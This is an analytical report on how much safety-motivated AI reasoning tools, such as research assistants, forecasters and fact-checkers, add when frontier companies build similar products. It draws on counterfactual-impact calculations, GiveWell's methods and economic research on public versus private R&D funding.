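# What safety-motivated AI reasoning tools add when frontier companies build similar products

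## Who builds AI tools for better reasoning, and what is being asked

Epistemic AI is a loose name for AI tools meant to help people form accurate beliefs. "Epistemic" means "relating to knowledge." People in the field also use "AI for epistemics" and "AI for human reasoning" to mean roughly the same thing.

Research assistants are the most familiar kind. Someone using Elicit types in a question, such as whether creatine improves memory, and the program searches academic papers and makes a table of what each one found. A forecasting system takes a question about the future that will have a definite answer by a definite date, gathers relevant news and past data, and returns a probability. FutureSearch, a small company, builds these systems. Fact-checkers compare a claim with the evidence for it. Hydrangea, a project by Zaria Jalan of the MIT Media Lab, labels social media posts whose claims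 differ from their sources. It is listed in Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*.

The category's boundaries are unclear. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI, also counts tools for moral and philosophical reflection as epistemic. But Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) classes negotiation aids and treaty-verification systems separately, as coordination tools. That distinction seems sensible, since two parties can negotiate efficiently while both are wrong about the facts.

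The people most relevant to this report want better research tools because they fear a catastrophe. They argue, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours does in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, that advanced AI could squeeze a century of progress into a decade, leaving governments and companies months for decisions that used to take years. Leaders who misunderstand their situation could then make irreversible errors, and better tools for finding out what is true would make those errors less likely. Some of the claims are very strong. In announcing its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the Future of Life Foundation told applicants that the work "could be decisive in averting existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

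### The builders, small and large

In this report, a safety-motivated project is a nonprofit, grant-funded or mission-driven effort that builds epistemic AI mainly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Elicit is probably the best known. It began inside Ought, a nonprofit research lab, and is now a company that sells subscriptions. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small nonprofit, makes Squiggle, a programming language for estimates in which a quantity can be a range of possible values instead of a single number. It also makes an assistant that uses a language model to write such estimates. Metaculus runs a public website where people forecast world events and build a track record, and hosts tournaments for AI forecasters. FutureSearch's founders came from Metaculus.

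The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), by contrast, is an incubator. It looks for people who might build such tools, pays them for a while and helps some of them start organisations. Oliver Sourbut, who works there, describes it as "a small, sharp team of researchers with a wide network" on his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

The other group is the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models and sell products built on them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic come up most often. They differ from the small projects in that they train the models themselves and have very large commercial budgets. Motive does not cleanly separate the two groups, because Anthropic's founders also gave safety as their reason for starting the company.

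Their products' overlap with epistemic AI is most obvious in research. All three companies offer a deep research feature in their general assistants, which searches many sources over several minutes and writes a report with citations. OpenAI and Google call it Deep Research, and Anthropic calls it Research. The overlap is less visible in forecasting and fact-checking, because customers don't need a separate product for either. They can ask a general assistant how likely a ceasefire is by December, or paste in an article and ask which of its claims are false. The quality of the answers differs between the two tasks.

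The small projects also depend on the large companies for general models, which are AI models trained for many tasks. Training one at the frontier costs far more than any charity in this field could raise, so most small projects rent access to a developer's model. They send it requests through an API, a paid interface for outside software, and get text back. They also write a scaffold, which is software that splits a task into steps, calls the model and other tools when needed, and combines the results.

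Squaretable, which David Nachman built in a day at a hackathon, is simple enough to show the division of labour. Someone facing a decision describes it. The language model helps to propose the options, the factors that matter, a weight for each factor, and a value for every option on every factor. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic:

score of an option = (weight 1 × value 1) + (weight 2 × value 2) + …

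and keeps the whole table on the screen, where the user can see which numbers produced the ranking. The judgement comes from the model; the scaffold contributes the layout and a sum that is certain to be correct. The write-up of the event, Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, praises the interface but records that Nachman did not seem to think much of the model's results. A stronger model behind the same API would presumably improve them with no further work from him. It might also produce a table just as good for anyone who asked a general assistant for one, and then there would be little reason to open Squaretable at all.

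### How small the field is

FLF's fellowship gives a fair idea of the scale. It ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, and paid each fellow between $25,000 and $50,000. Fellows could work in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area, received advice from experts in related fields, and were expected to scope and start pilot projects. FLF invited fellows to present their work at the end to possible funders, including FLF itself. It described the programme as somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator, and said from the start that it might continue to support some fellows or help them found organisations.

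Several projects from FLF's 2025 cohort were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support, according to a reply posted on FLF's behalf no later than February 2026 in the comments under an article in Forethought's newsletter. The reply also said that FLF was considering further fellowships but had not decided. This is thin evidence of success, because "several" could mean three or fifteen, and FLF's support for projects it helped start does not show that anyone outside the field uses them.

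In 2026 FLF ran a competition, announced in *Lab leaks black holes and eggs epistemic case study*, with about $200,000 set aside for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Entrants had to devise ways of using AI to turn a messy body of evidence into a knowledge base that other people could check and extend. FLF supplied three test cases: the origin of COVID-19, the old worry that the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for you. The COVID-19 case shows why such a knowledge base would be useful, because six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave odds of a laboratory leak against a natural origin that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. By 1 October 2026 FLF had announced more than $200,000 in awards and said that it was still investing in the area.

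FLF also positioned the competition against commercial products. It thinks deep research tools and the memory features of AI assistants already do parts of the job, but mostly produce results fitted to one user's context, which other people cannot easily combine, reuse or defend under hostile scrutiny. It asked for "something like a superior deep research". So at least one funder considers frontier developers' products when deciding what to fund, and has named a gap it thinks they leave, though that gap may not last.

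Other programmes give smaller grants. The Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human autonomy, makes truth-seeking grants together with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation. Grants are typically $1,000 to $10,000, and recipients have 90 days to build a prototype. FIRE put the total pool at $1 million, part of it in computing credits. When the Cosmos Institute announced the second cohort, it said it had backed more than 100 projects through the programme. A later announcement, *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees*, divided the recipients among three tracks, only one of them for truth-seeking. Cosmos and FIRE care chiefly about open inquiry and independent thought, so not every project they fund is safety-motivated in the sense above, though the tools look similar.

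Squaretable appeared at a hackathon that Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, ran with Elicit early in 2025. About 40 people came, and the judges saw nine projects after roughly eight hours of building. Three winners split $10,000, and two of them were teams from Elicit. Austin Chen of Manifund told the participants that the field was tiny and that nearly everyone who cared about it might be in the room. The organisers acknowledged weak points, including an "unclear path to deployment" for what people had built. The same few names keep recurring. For example, FLF thanked Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, who opened the hackathon, for help with its competition the following year.

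80,000 Hours says the handful of projects in the area is tiny compared with the billions going into more broadly capable AI. Individual pay also differs. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that Anthropic is offering $100,000 to $167,000 for a four-month fellowship, or about $6,000 to $10,000 a week, compared with the $2,000 to $4,000 a week that FLF paid.

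One of the two fellowship tracks is for scholars in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. They will design tests and training environments for questions that have no single checkable answer, such as how to weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. The other track is for scientists, and Anthropic says that material from a pilot group of more than 20 of them already informs how it trains Claude, its general model. A safety-motivated project might have taken on much of this work, but it is being done inside a frontier developer to improve that developer's model.

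### The question

80,000 Hours wants more people to work in this field, but it also raises an objection. Frontier companies are competing to build models that reason well, and customers will pay for many of the tools on the list. So the tools may be built anyway, and a person who wants to do good might do better to work on something else.

If the companies will build these tools anyway, what does a small project change?

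People usually frame this as a question of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. Suppose a charity releases a citation checker in January and ten thousand people come to rely on it. If general assistants would have checked citations equally well from June, the charity has given its users about five extra months of citation checking, and perhaps some lasting effects from them. If the assistants could already do it in January, the charity has added almost nothing. It has ten thousand users in both cases, so usage figures alone are not enough to determine a project's impact. Nobody can observe the default path, which is how the tools and their use would have developed without the project, so it has to be estimated, and reasonable people will estimate it differently.

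A tool has to improve people's thinking before there is any benefit to compare with the default path. As the hackathon's key challenge, Stuhlmüller asked what evidence would show that a tool does this and is not just "a fun UI with knobs to play with."

If a tool does help, the project behind it could make a difference in several ways. Most simply, people may get the tool earlier than they otherwise would have. The project's version may be better than the commercial one in an important respect, such as accuracy or how easily readers can check its sources. It may reach users whom the companies neglect because they are few or cannot pay. Even a project that hardly anyone uses could influence what the companies build, if they adopt its methods or tests or hire its staff. The project may also make no difference. Even 80,000 Hours expects some work in this area to have very little impact, and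 thinks some could do harm.

Which of these is right affects where a lot of effort should go. Forethought thinks that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up helpful AI applications, a broader category that includes epistemic AI, and that the right share could later exceed half. 80,000 Hours suggests that a few hundred people should work on tools for reasoning and coordination for now, but says it may be underrating the area.

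## How to calculate what a project adds

For the citation checker, two dates were enough: January, when the charity released it, and June, when general assistants caught up. A fuller estimate also has to cover how many people use such tools, how much the tools help them, and what else the builders could have done. The calculation looks like this:

impact = sum over all months of [weight × (use × quality with the project − use × quality on the default path)] − what the same money and staff would have achieved elsewhere

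Use is the amount of work people do with tools of this kind in a month. Quality is the benefit per unit of work, such as hours saved or errors avoided. Quality can be negative, since a tool that makes people confident in false answers leaves them worse off than they would be without it.

The calculation has to include use and quality for everyone who works with any tool of this kind, including the frontier developers' customers. A funder who counts only the project's own users will overstate the benefit to someone who switches from a rival, because she gains only the difference between the two tools. Counting this way can also understate what the project adds. If a company copies the project's best feature and a million people get it sooner, their gain should be included even though none of them has heard of the project.

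The weight is how much good decisions matter in a given month. Most months can have a weight of 1, but people who fear a catastrophe from AI think a few may deserve far more. Forethought relies on this when it argues that small speed-ups could be crucial, because a protective tool might arrive just before the danger it protects against instead of just after. Nobody can measure these weights, and an enthusiast could make almost any project look worthwhile by choosing high ones, so it seems wise to do the sum first with every weight set to 1.

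The last term is what the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere. *Revisiting leverage* (2018), by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mostly on global health, gives a simple example. A charity's programme saves 1,000 lives but draws in $5,000 of government money that would otherwise have saved 250. GiveWell credits the charity with saving 750 lives.

What a project adds therefore depends partly on where its money comes from. A forum post, *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual use of its funding*, calls impact "largely a function of what the donor would have done otherwise." A grant from a careful funder who would have found something nearly as good adds less than the same grant from someone who would have spent the money on a new kitchen. Similarly, hiring an engineer who would otherwise have done useful safety research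 adds less than hiring one who would have worked on advertising.

The calculation also depends on which decision the funder is making. GiveWell (2021) imagines a charity that can spend its first $1 million on mosquito nets at $5,000 per life saved, and its next $2 million at $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000. Likewise, a grant for a software project's third year should be compared with the project closing after two years, because the first two have already happened.

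### The lead and the observed gap

Suppose a charity releases a tool in January and a large company releases its equivalent the following January. The charity deserves credit for its counterfactual lead, which is the time between its release and the date when an equivalent would have appeared if the charity had never existed. That lead may differ from the observed gap of 12 months.

The observed gap can overstate the project's lead. For example, a startup might have planned to release the same tool in May but dropped the idea when it saw the charity giving one away. The actual lead would then be four months. This is hard to detect because startups rarely announce that they have abandoned a plan.

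The gap can also understate the lead. Perhaps the company saw the charity's tool, worried about losing customers, and moved its launch forward from July. The lead is then 18 months. During the last six, most people may be using the company's product, but they have it early because of the charity, so the charity's own usage figures would miss much of its impact.

If both stories are true, the lead is still four months, because the startup's tool would have been available in May whatever the company did.

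Forethought guesses that a project's lead may be only a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable or most fashionable applications, but could be many months or even years where the commercial incentive is weak or the application is hard to envision. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that the market may take a year or two to compensate for a charity's investment. These are informed guesses that are not based on a data set.

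### An advantage that fades

A single lead figure treats the advantage as constant until the day it disappears. Often the assistants will catch up gradually instead, and a half-life is a convenient way to describe that. If the tool starts with an advantage of g per month, and the advantage halves every h months, then

advantage after t months = g × 2^(−t/h)

and adding this up over all future time gives

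total = g × h / ln 2

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so the total is about 1.44 × g × h. For example, an advantage with a half-life of six months is worth the same as one that stays at full strength for 8.7 months and then vanishes.

This example uses invented numbers. A research tool has 10,000 users, and each initially saves 4 hours a month compared with using a general assistant, which adds up to 40,000 hours a month. If that advantage halves every 6 months, the total saved is 40,000 × 6 / 0.693, or about 346,000 hours.

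Now suppose that 60% of the users would otherwise have found an equally good rival tool. Those users gain nothing from the project, which leaves about 138,000 hours. The results for other half-lives are as follows.

| Half-life of the advantage | Hours saved, all users | Hours saved, without the 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 173,000 | 69,000 |
| 6 months | 346,000 | 138,000 |
| 24 months | 1,385,000 | 554,000 |

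The half-life affects the answer here more than anything else. Raising it from 3 months to 24 multiplies the answer by eight, while removing 60% of the users divides it by two and a half. A funder who knows the exact number of users, but only that the half-life is between 3 and 24 months, knows little about the project's impact.

Delays also reduce what the project adds. If a tool whose advantage has a six-month half-life ships six months late while the assistants keep improving, it starts with half that advantage gone, and the 138,000 hours fall to 69,000.

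The weights change the total much only if the important months come early. If decisions made in the first three months count ten times as much as later ones, the 138,000 hours become about 504,000 weighted hours. If the three crucial months start two years after release, the same tenfold weight raises the total only to about 161,000, because a sixteenth of the advantage is left by then. Someone who expects the critical period to begin in two years should therefore prefer a project whose advantage fades slowly or one that starts later.

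The example leaves out a lot, including changes in the number of users and any improvements the project makes to its tool. It also measures the benefit in hours, which are easier to count but are a poor unit for a project meant to prevent a catastrophe, since people can save time and still make the same bad decisions.

### Measuring the inputs

The most direct way to measure quality is a head-to-head trial. The project recruits people with real questions to answer, gives a random half of them its own tool and the other half the best general assistant, and compares the results. The control group needs the assistant because a comparison with people who have no AI would measure the benefit of AI in general, most of which users could get without the project.

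Even with random assignment, people in the control group may try the other tool after hours. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous chemistry and biology, warns about this and about participants who know each other and share information. Both make the two groups more alike, so the trial understates the project's advantage.

Another difficulty is that the company may improve its assistant halfway through the trial, which would then have compared the tool with two different products. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the length of a study. That makes the comparison cleaner, but people may have stopped using that version by the time the results come out, in which case the published advantage is too large. The guidelines treat a single trial as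 evidence about one combination of users, tasks and model. They also warn that fluent or wordy AI output can raise scores without improving the skill that the researchers meant to measure.

Who takes part in a trial, and which tasks they submit, can also skew its results. In August 2025 METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, began a trial with 57 experienced open-source programmers. They submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Some programmers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR's raw estimate was that AI cut the time per task by 18% for programmers who had been in an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, with margins of error that included no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because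 the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing.

A trial of a specialised tool against a general assistant should have less of this problem, because nobody has to work unaided. But a project's keenest users may still refuse to give up its tool for a month, and without them the tool's advantage will look too small. Recruiting only existing users makes the advantage look too large, because they have already learned how to get good results from the tool.

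Two trials some months apart give an estimate of the half-life:

h = months between trials × ln 2 / ln(first advantage / second advantage)

If the tool saves 4 hours a month in January and 3 in July, the half-life is about 14 months. But if the July figure could be wrong by half an hour in either direction, the half-life could be anything from 9 to 31 months. Small trials will therefore not be able to give a precise estimate of the half-life, which is the most important number in the calculation.

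Projects usually estimate the share of users who would otherwise have used a rival by asking users what they would have done without the project. This is easy, but METR found that even programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable, and the survey question is surely harder to answer. The answers can also make the project look more important than it is, because people who settled on one tool a year ago may not know how good the alternatives have become, and because people may be polite. When GiveWell (2026) looked back at grants to five health programmes, it was cautious about praise from government officials, who might feel pressure to be positive, especially with the grantee in the room.

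It is better to observe what people do. A project could look at where its users went during an outage, or pay a random sample of them to stop using the tool for a month and record what they used instead. Even these methods are biased in the project's favour, because they show only the alternatives that exist now, and the project may have discouraged people from building others.

Usage data from around a rival's launch is a third source. Economists use the diversion ratio to measure how demand shifts between products when the price or availability of one changes. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for such shifts on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps send requests to many companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell, but use of other companies' models did not visibly change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash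 the same month, none of the comparison models lost usage, so the new model seemed to add to total usage. A small project could check its own usage records in the same way whenever a frontier developer launches a similar product.

Fradkin points out that these comparisons need strong assumptions. They assume that nothing else that affects demand as much happens at about the same time, and that the launch itself doesn't bring people to the platform or drive them away. Daily usage on OpenRouter rose about fivefold between January and April 2025, and in a market growing that fast, a tool can lose many users to a rival while its total still rises. Fradkin also found that the same app often used several models at once. If a project's users do the same, they may keep their accounts but take their harder questions elsewhere, which a count of active users would not show. A drop in usage may also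 have nothing to do with a rival. For example, an academic search tool that loses a third of its traffic in June may only have lost students who left for the summer.

### How GiveWell estimates the default path

Global health funders have faced this problem for years, and one grant GiveWell recommended closely resembles a project that gets a tool to people early. In January 2022 GiveWell recommended $5 million for PATH, a health nonprofit, to help introduce a malaria vaccine in parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. GiveWell expected those areas to get the vaccine in January 2024 without the grant, and thought PATH's help with training and logistics would bring that date forward by a year.

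GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) describes how GiveWell later checked this. Vaccination began in Malawi in November 2022, in Ghana in February 2023 and in Kenya in March 2023. To estimate when it would have begun without the grant, GiveWell asked Gavi, the organisation through which countries got the vaccine, and the World Health Organization (WHO). Gavi's head of malaria vaccines called January 2024 a conservative estimate of the earliest possible start. WHO staff thought January 2024 most likely, but said that the last quarter of 2023 might have been possible. If vaccination would otherwise have started in January 2024, the grant brought it forward by 10 to 14 months, depending on the country. With an October 2023 start, the gain for Kenya would fall to seven months.

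GiveWell then estimated the "wedge", the bracketed part of the formula above, which is the difference between vaccination coverage with the grant and the coverage it would have expected without it. According to government data, 69% of eligible children had received three doses in 2023 and 77% in 2024. If the same rollout had happened a year later, the wedge would be 69 percentage points in 2023 and 8 in 2024. GiveWell's best guess in hindsight was that the grant did about 14 times as much good as giving the money to poor people as cash, the same as its original estimate.

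I would be wrong to call this a measurement, and GiveWell does not call it one.

The estimated date without the grant is based on a few conversations, and the WHO staff had helped oversee the rollout. GiveWell spoke to nobody in the three countries and says it should have. Measurements of what happened can also be unreliable. For an iron supplement programme in India, surveys commissioned by the grantee showed coverage rising by 34 percentage points, while government data showed a rise of 17.

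The interviews would be harder for an AI project, because Gavi had a schedule and was willing to discuss it, whereas frontier developers mostly keep their product plans private. Before launching, a project could partly make up for this by asking independent forecasters when a general assistant will match its tool on a fixed set of tasks.

GiveWell also estimates whether another funder would have paid. This is separate from whether another developer would have built the same thing, and a project can fail either test. *The fungibility question* (GiveWell, 2024) uses the example of a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell put the chance that one of two large malaria funders would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It also counts the good that the displaced money would do elsewhere, valuing the Global Fund's alternative spending at about 14%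 as much as the programme. In a simplified version of the calculation, a grant keeps (1 − p) + p × 0.14 of its apparent value, where p is the chance that someone else would have paid. This is 83% in Sokoto and 44% in Togo.

A GiveWell employee told a reader that the probabilities were "necessarily subjective guesses." GiveWell has occasionally checked them by looking at how often programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. Funders of epistemic AI could check whether the applicants they rejected found other funding, and whether anyone else built the tool. Rejected ideas are probably weaker than accepted ones, though, so this check would tend to overstate how much accepted projects needed the funder.

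When the default path is too uncertain for these calculations, GiveWell works backwards from the effect a grant would need to have. *PATH — Technical Assistance to Support Malaria Vaccines Rollout* (2025) covers a later grant of $18.2 million for five countries where the vaccine was going to be introduced anyway. GiveWell could not say how much PATH would raise coverage, so it calculated the increase needed to make the grant worthwhile, which was an average of 1.8 percentage points. GiveWell thought an increase of that size was likely enough to justify the grant.

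The same calculation works for the invented research tool. Say that the project costs $1 million, that an hour of a user's time is worth $30, and that the funder could get $3 of benefit for every dollar spent elsewhere. The $3 replaces the last term in the formula, so there is nothing more to subtract. To match the $3 million of benefit available elsewhere, the tool has to save 100,000 hours. Excluding the 60% of users who had a good alternative, it saves 16,000 hours a month at first, and the total reaches 100,000 if the half-life of its advantage is at least 4.3 months. The funder therefore doesn't need to settle whether the half-life is 6 months or 24, only whether general assistants are likely to close half the gap within about four months.

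## When commercial investment replaces the work

The break-even calculation for the research tool assumes that everyone else would behave the same way whether or not the tool existed, but other builders and their investors may react to it. Suppose a charity releases a free claim checker for newsrooms. An investor who was about to back a startup with the same idea sees that newsrooms already have one and puts her money into accounting software instead. This is called substitution. The charity does work that someone else would otherwise have done, so total output rises by less than the charity produces.

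The launch could also have the opposite effect, called crowding in. If the investor had doubted that newsrooms wanted a claim checker, and then 200 of them sign up in the first month, she may back the startup after all. The net result is

change in total investment = what the project spends − what others withdraw + what others add

If the charity spends $1 million and investors withdraw $600,000, funding for claim checking rises by only $400,000. If the launch also persuades a large company to spend $800,000 on claim checking that it would otherwise have spent elsewhere, funding rises by $1.2 million, though the charity's accounts show the same $1 million in spending in both cases.

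The good that the displaced $600,000 does elsewhere also counts, as it does in GiveWell's estimates. Accounting software probably does little to prevent catastrophes, so a funder who cares about them should count most of that money as lost. Less would be lost if the investor had moved to another tool for finding out what is true.

### How the market might respond

According to Forethought, market forces could limit what a charity adds because companies may have taken the best opportunities first. For example, if drug companies will pay well for summaries of medical papers, several startups are probably selling them already, and another seller would make little difference.

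The market may also adjust after the charity moves a tool ahead of where it would have been. Companies see less left to gain and do less of the work themselves, and eventually the tool is back on its old path. Forethought thinks this will tend to happen unless the charity keeps pushing. If the charity puts claim checkers six months ahead, and the gap closes steadily over the next 18 months because investors hold back, users get an average lead of three months during that period and none afterwards. This could happen even if the charity spends the whole period improving its tool.

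Forethought doesn't think either problem is fatal. The adjustment may take a year or two, which could be long enough if the important decisions fall within that time. A charity can also choose applications that the market rewards poorly, or work that is slow to automate because it needs human input or biological experiments. Or it can try to show that an application is valuable so that companies invest in it.

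These replies are in some tension. If the users of a tool can't pay, companies have little reason to copy it, however well it works. A demonstration should attract the most investment where customers would pay and companies haven't noticed this, but in those cases a company might soon have noticed anyway. A project can aim for little substitution or a lot of crowding in, but getting both will probably be hard.

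Forethought argues that an extra builder should usually be able to speed something up, because AI is a growth industry where money and talent are still flowing in to fill untaken openings. It also finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key application forward by decades. Based on this sort of reasoning, it guesses that a project could bring obviously profitable tools forward by a few weeks and some others by years.

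Lizka Vaintrob, one of the two authors, gave more of the reasoning in a podcast recorded in early 2025. She thinks models can often do a task months before anyone turns the ability into a usable product. She also said that 80% or 90% of the latest startups at Y Combinator, a well-known incubator, were working on AI, and that people who run incubators were calling it the best time to start an AI company. She took this as a sign that many openings were still unfilled. That seems right, but if nearly every startup at a leading incubator is looking for something to do with AI, profitable openings may soon be filled.

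Vaintrob accepted that the market might "just step out of whatever you step into." She suggested several ways to draw investors in, including early prototypes, prizes, conferences, and a promise to pay any developer whose fact-checker attracts enough users. Promising payment has an advantage over building the fact-checker, because the funder doesn't compete with the companies it hopes to attract.

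### A few hundred people, or 30% of a field

80,000 Hours is more cautious, but it gives two main replies to its own objection that companies may build these tools anyway. The first is that a project can speed up the development of later tools even after a competitor overtakes it, because it may have attracted investment or produced knowledge that helps others reach the next milestone sooner. The second is that some useful products have few paying customers. For instance, financial traders will pay for forecasts that help them trade, but there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things or to build good tools for reasoning about ethics.

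80,000 Hours also warns that people who wait for the market may get good decision-making tools only after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By then it might be too late to use the tools to avoid a catastrophe. To show how slowly products can follow technology, it notes that scientists had proved the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. This example is weaker than it looks, because nobody could have made a COVID-19 vaccine before the virus existed. The relevant delay is the time between the outbreak and the vaccines, which was less than a year.

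80,000 Hours wants a few hundred people working on tools for reasoning and coordination, while Forethought's figure is 30% of those working on existential risk. In a field of a thousand people, 30% is 300, so the figures conflict only if the field is much larger than that. Forethought's share also includes people 80,000 Hours isn't counting, such as those who use AI to automate safety research or to detect new pathogens.

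80,000 Hours describes Forethought as more optimistic. Their remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about how many people should enter a field before anyone knows which work in it is useful. Neither organisation bases its number on data about how investors respond to charities.

### What happened when governments paid for research

The closest large body of evidence is about public research funding. Governments have long paid for research that companies might have paid for themselves, and economists have studied how companies respond.

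*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviews 35 years of this work on research and development (R&D). It starts with a simple model in which a firm ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds them in that order until the next one would earn less than the firm's cost of capital. If the government pays for a project near the top of the list, the firm would have done it anyway and can reduce its own spending. The total amount of research increases when the government pays for a project below the cut-off.

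A grant may also make a firm's other projects cheaper by paying for equipment or training, or signal that the government will buy the results. But rival firms may cut their own research if they expect the recipient to reach the market first.

A funder should therefore pick projects that firms would not pay for. David and colleagues point out that officials are often under pressure to do the opposite, because they want a high success rate and the projects most likely to succeed are often those that private investors also like. A funder of epistemic AI who favours applicants with fast-growing user numbers could easily make the same mistake.

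Of the 33 results in the review, 11 showed net substitution. They were distributed unevenly:

| Level of the data | US data only | Other countries' data |
|---|---|---|
| Single firms or parts of firms | 7 of 12 show substitution | 2 of 7 |
| Whole industries or countries | 2 of 9 | 0 of 5 |

The paper warns against settling the question by counting results. The table, for example, shows almost no substitution in data on whole industries, but this could be misleading. A scientific breakthrough may attract public and private money at the same time, which looks like crowding in even if neither affected the other. Public money can also push up scientists' pay, so that companies spend more on research without doing more of it.

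The first problem will be severe for anyone who tries to measure crowding-in for AI tools. Investment in AI has risen so much that private money would have followed many charitable grants even if the grants had no effect.

### Small grants to young companies

Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, found a way round this. The US Department of Energy gives small companies early-stage grants of up to $150,000 to test whether an idea works. Officials rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many will get money. The average competition has 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. A company just above the cutoff for funding should be much like one just below it, so the grant probably explains any later difference between them.

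Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) found that an early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reported a rise from 10% to 19%. The effects were larger for companies that were short of money. Howell thinks the grant probably did not impress investors as a stamp of approval, which suggests it helped by paying for early testing.

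Sources agree less on the size of the effect on patents. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite the 2017 paper for a rise of at least 30% in patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) gives about 250%. I trust the direction of this result more than either number.

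The effect of a grant seems to depend heavily on who receives it. In the 2019 report, each previous award reduced the effect of a new one on patents by 20%. A later grant of up to $1 million had no detectable effect on employment, revenue or wages. Howell's research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, adds that the grants seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. According to Howell's slides for the National Academies, an older study of the same federal programme, Wallsten (2000), compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants and found that the awards displaced private research spending. The comparison group was small, however, and its members may have been weaker companies to begin with.

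These grants resemble the Future of Life Foundation's fellowships and the prizes at Manifund's hackathon, which also give modest sums to people with unproven ideas. But energy startups have unusual trouble raising money. Cohen et al. (2026) say the department's programme faces thin private markets, high technical uncertainty and long development times. An AI tool can start as a day's work at a hackathon, and investors are keen on AI. So a grant to an AI startup with paying customers will probably displace more private money than Howell found, while a grant for a tool whose users can't pay may displace about as little as Howell found. A third or fourth grant to an established company that sells subscriptions looks even riskier.

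Howell's comparison of grant winners with losing applicants also cannot by itself show whether grants bring new money into the field. If a grant helps one company win an investor who would otherwise have backed a losing applicant, the winner does better and the loser does worse, but total investment is unchanged.

Private investment can also follow a grant without being caused by it. Many American states give tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. NBER's summary reports that the credits raised the number of such investments by about 18% but did not appear to create more high-tech companies or jobs, partly because founders' relatives and company insiders who would have invested anyway now counted as angels. A charity that reports $2 million of follow-on investment should likewise ask how much of it would have come without the grant.

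### Research that anyone can use

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studies whole areas of research, which avoids the problem of winners taking money from losers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, scores applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. Near the cut-off, getting funded is mostly a matter of luck, so some areas receive more than expected in a given year and others less. The paper compares how many related patents private companies later took out in the lucky and unlucky areas.

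An extra $10 million of public money for an area led to about 2.7 extra private patents. If that money had only replaced companies' own research, the expected number would be zero. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.4. The paper's other estimates, which do not rely on luck near the cut-off, are somewhat higher and more precise, but more open to bias. There was also no sign that companies had cut investment in other areas to pay for the extra work.

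More patents do not prove that companies spent more. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that NIH-funded research could have made companies' research more productive while they spent less on it. That would still be a good result for someone who cares about better medicines.

Over half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had meant to study. This is encouraging for projects that publish data sets, tests or methods, since much of their benefit may also come from products the funder never had in mind. It is much weaker evidence about finished apps, because companies can build on a published data set but would have to compete with a free app.

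The timing is less encouraging. David and colleagues describe a study of the American drug industry in which private research spending took six to eight years to respond to public basic research. Software companies can presumably react much faster, but if they took even two years, the invented research tool, with its six-month half-life, would have little advantage left when the new investment arrived.

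### Larger budgets, and work that changes hands

The most favourable recent estimate comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025), which used data on industries in rich countries and on French firms. Moretti and colleagues looked at changes in government research funding that they could predict from defence budgets, which presumably depend more on military needs than on an industry's commercial prospects. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. In an industry where the government spends $100 million and companies spend $200 million, another $10 million of public money would bring in $10 million to $12 million of private money.

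That ratio does not apply to a charity. Defence ministries spend on a different scale, and they often buy what the research produces, which gives companies a reason to invest that a small grant does not. Vaintrob's idea of paying for a widely used fact-checker is a modest version of the same incentive. Recent studies do not all agree, either. Santoleri et al. say that the evidence on research subsidies is inconclusive and that newer studies with more rigorous methods still report mixed results.

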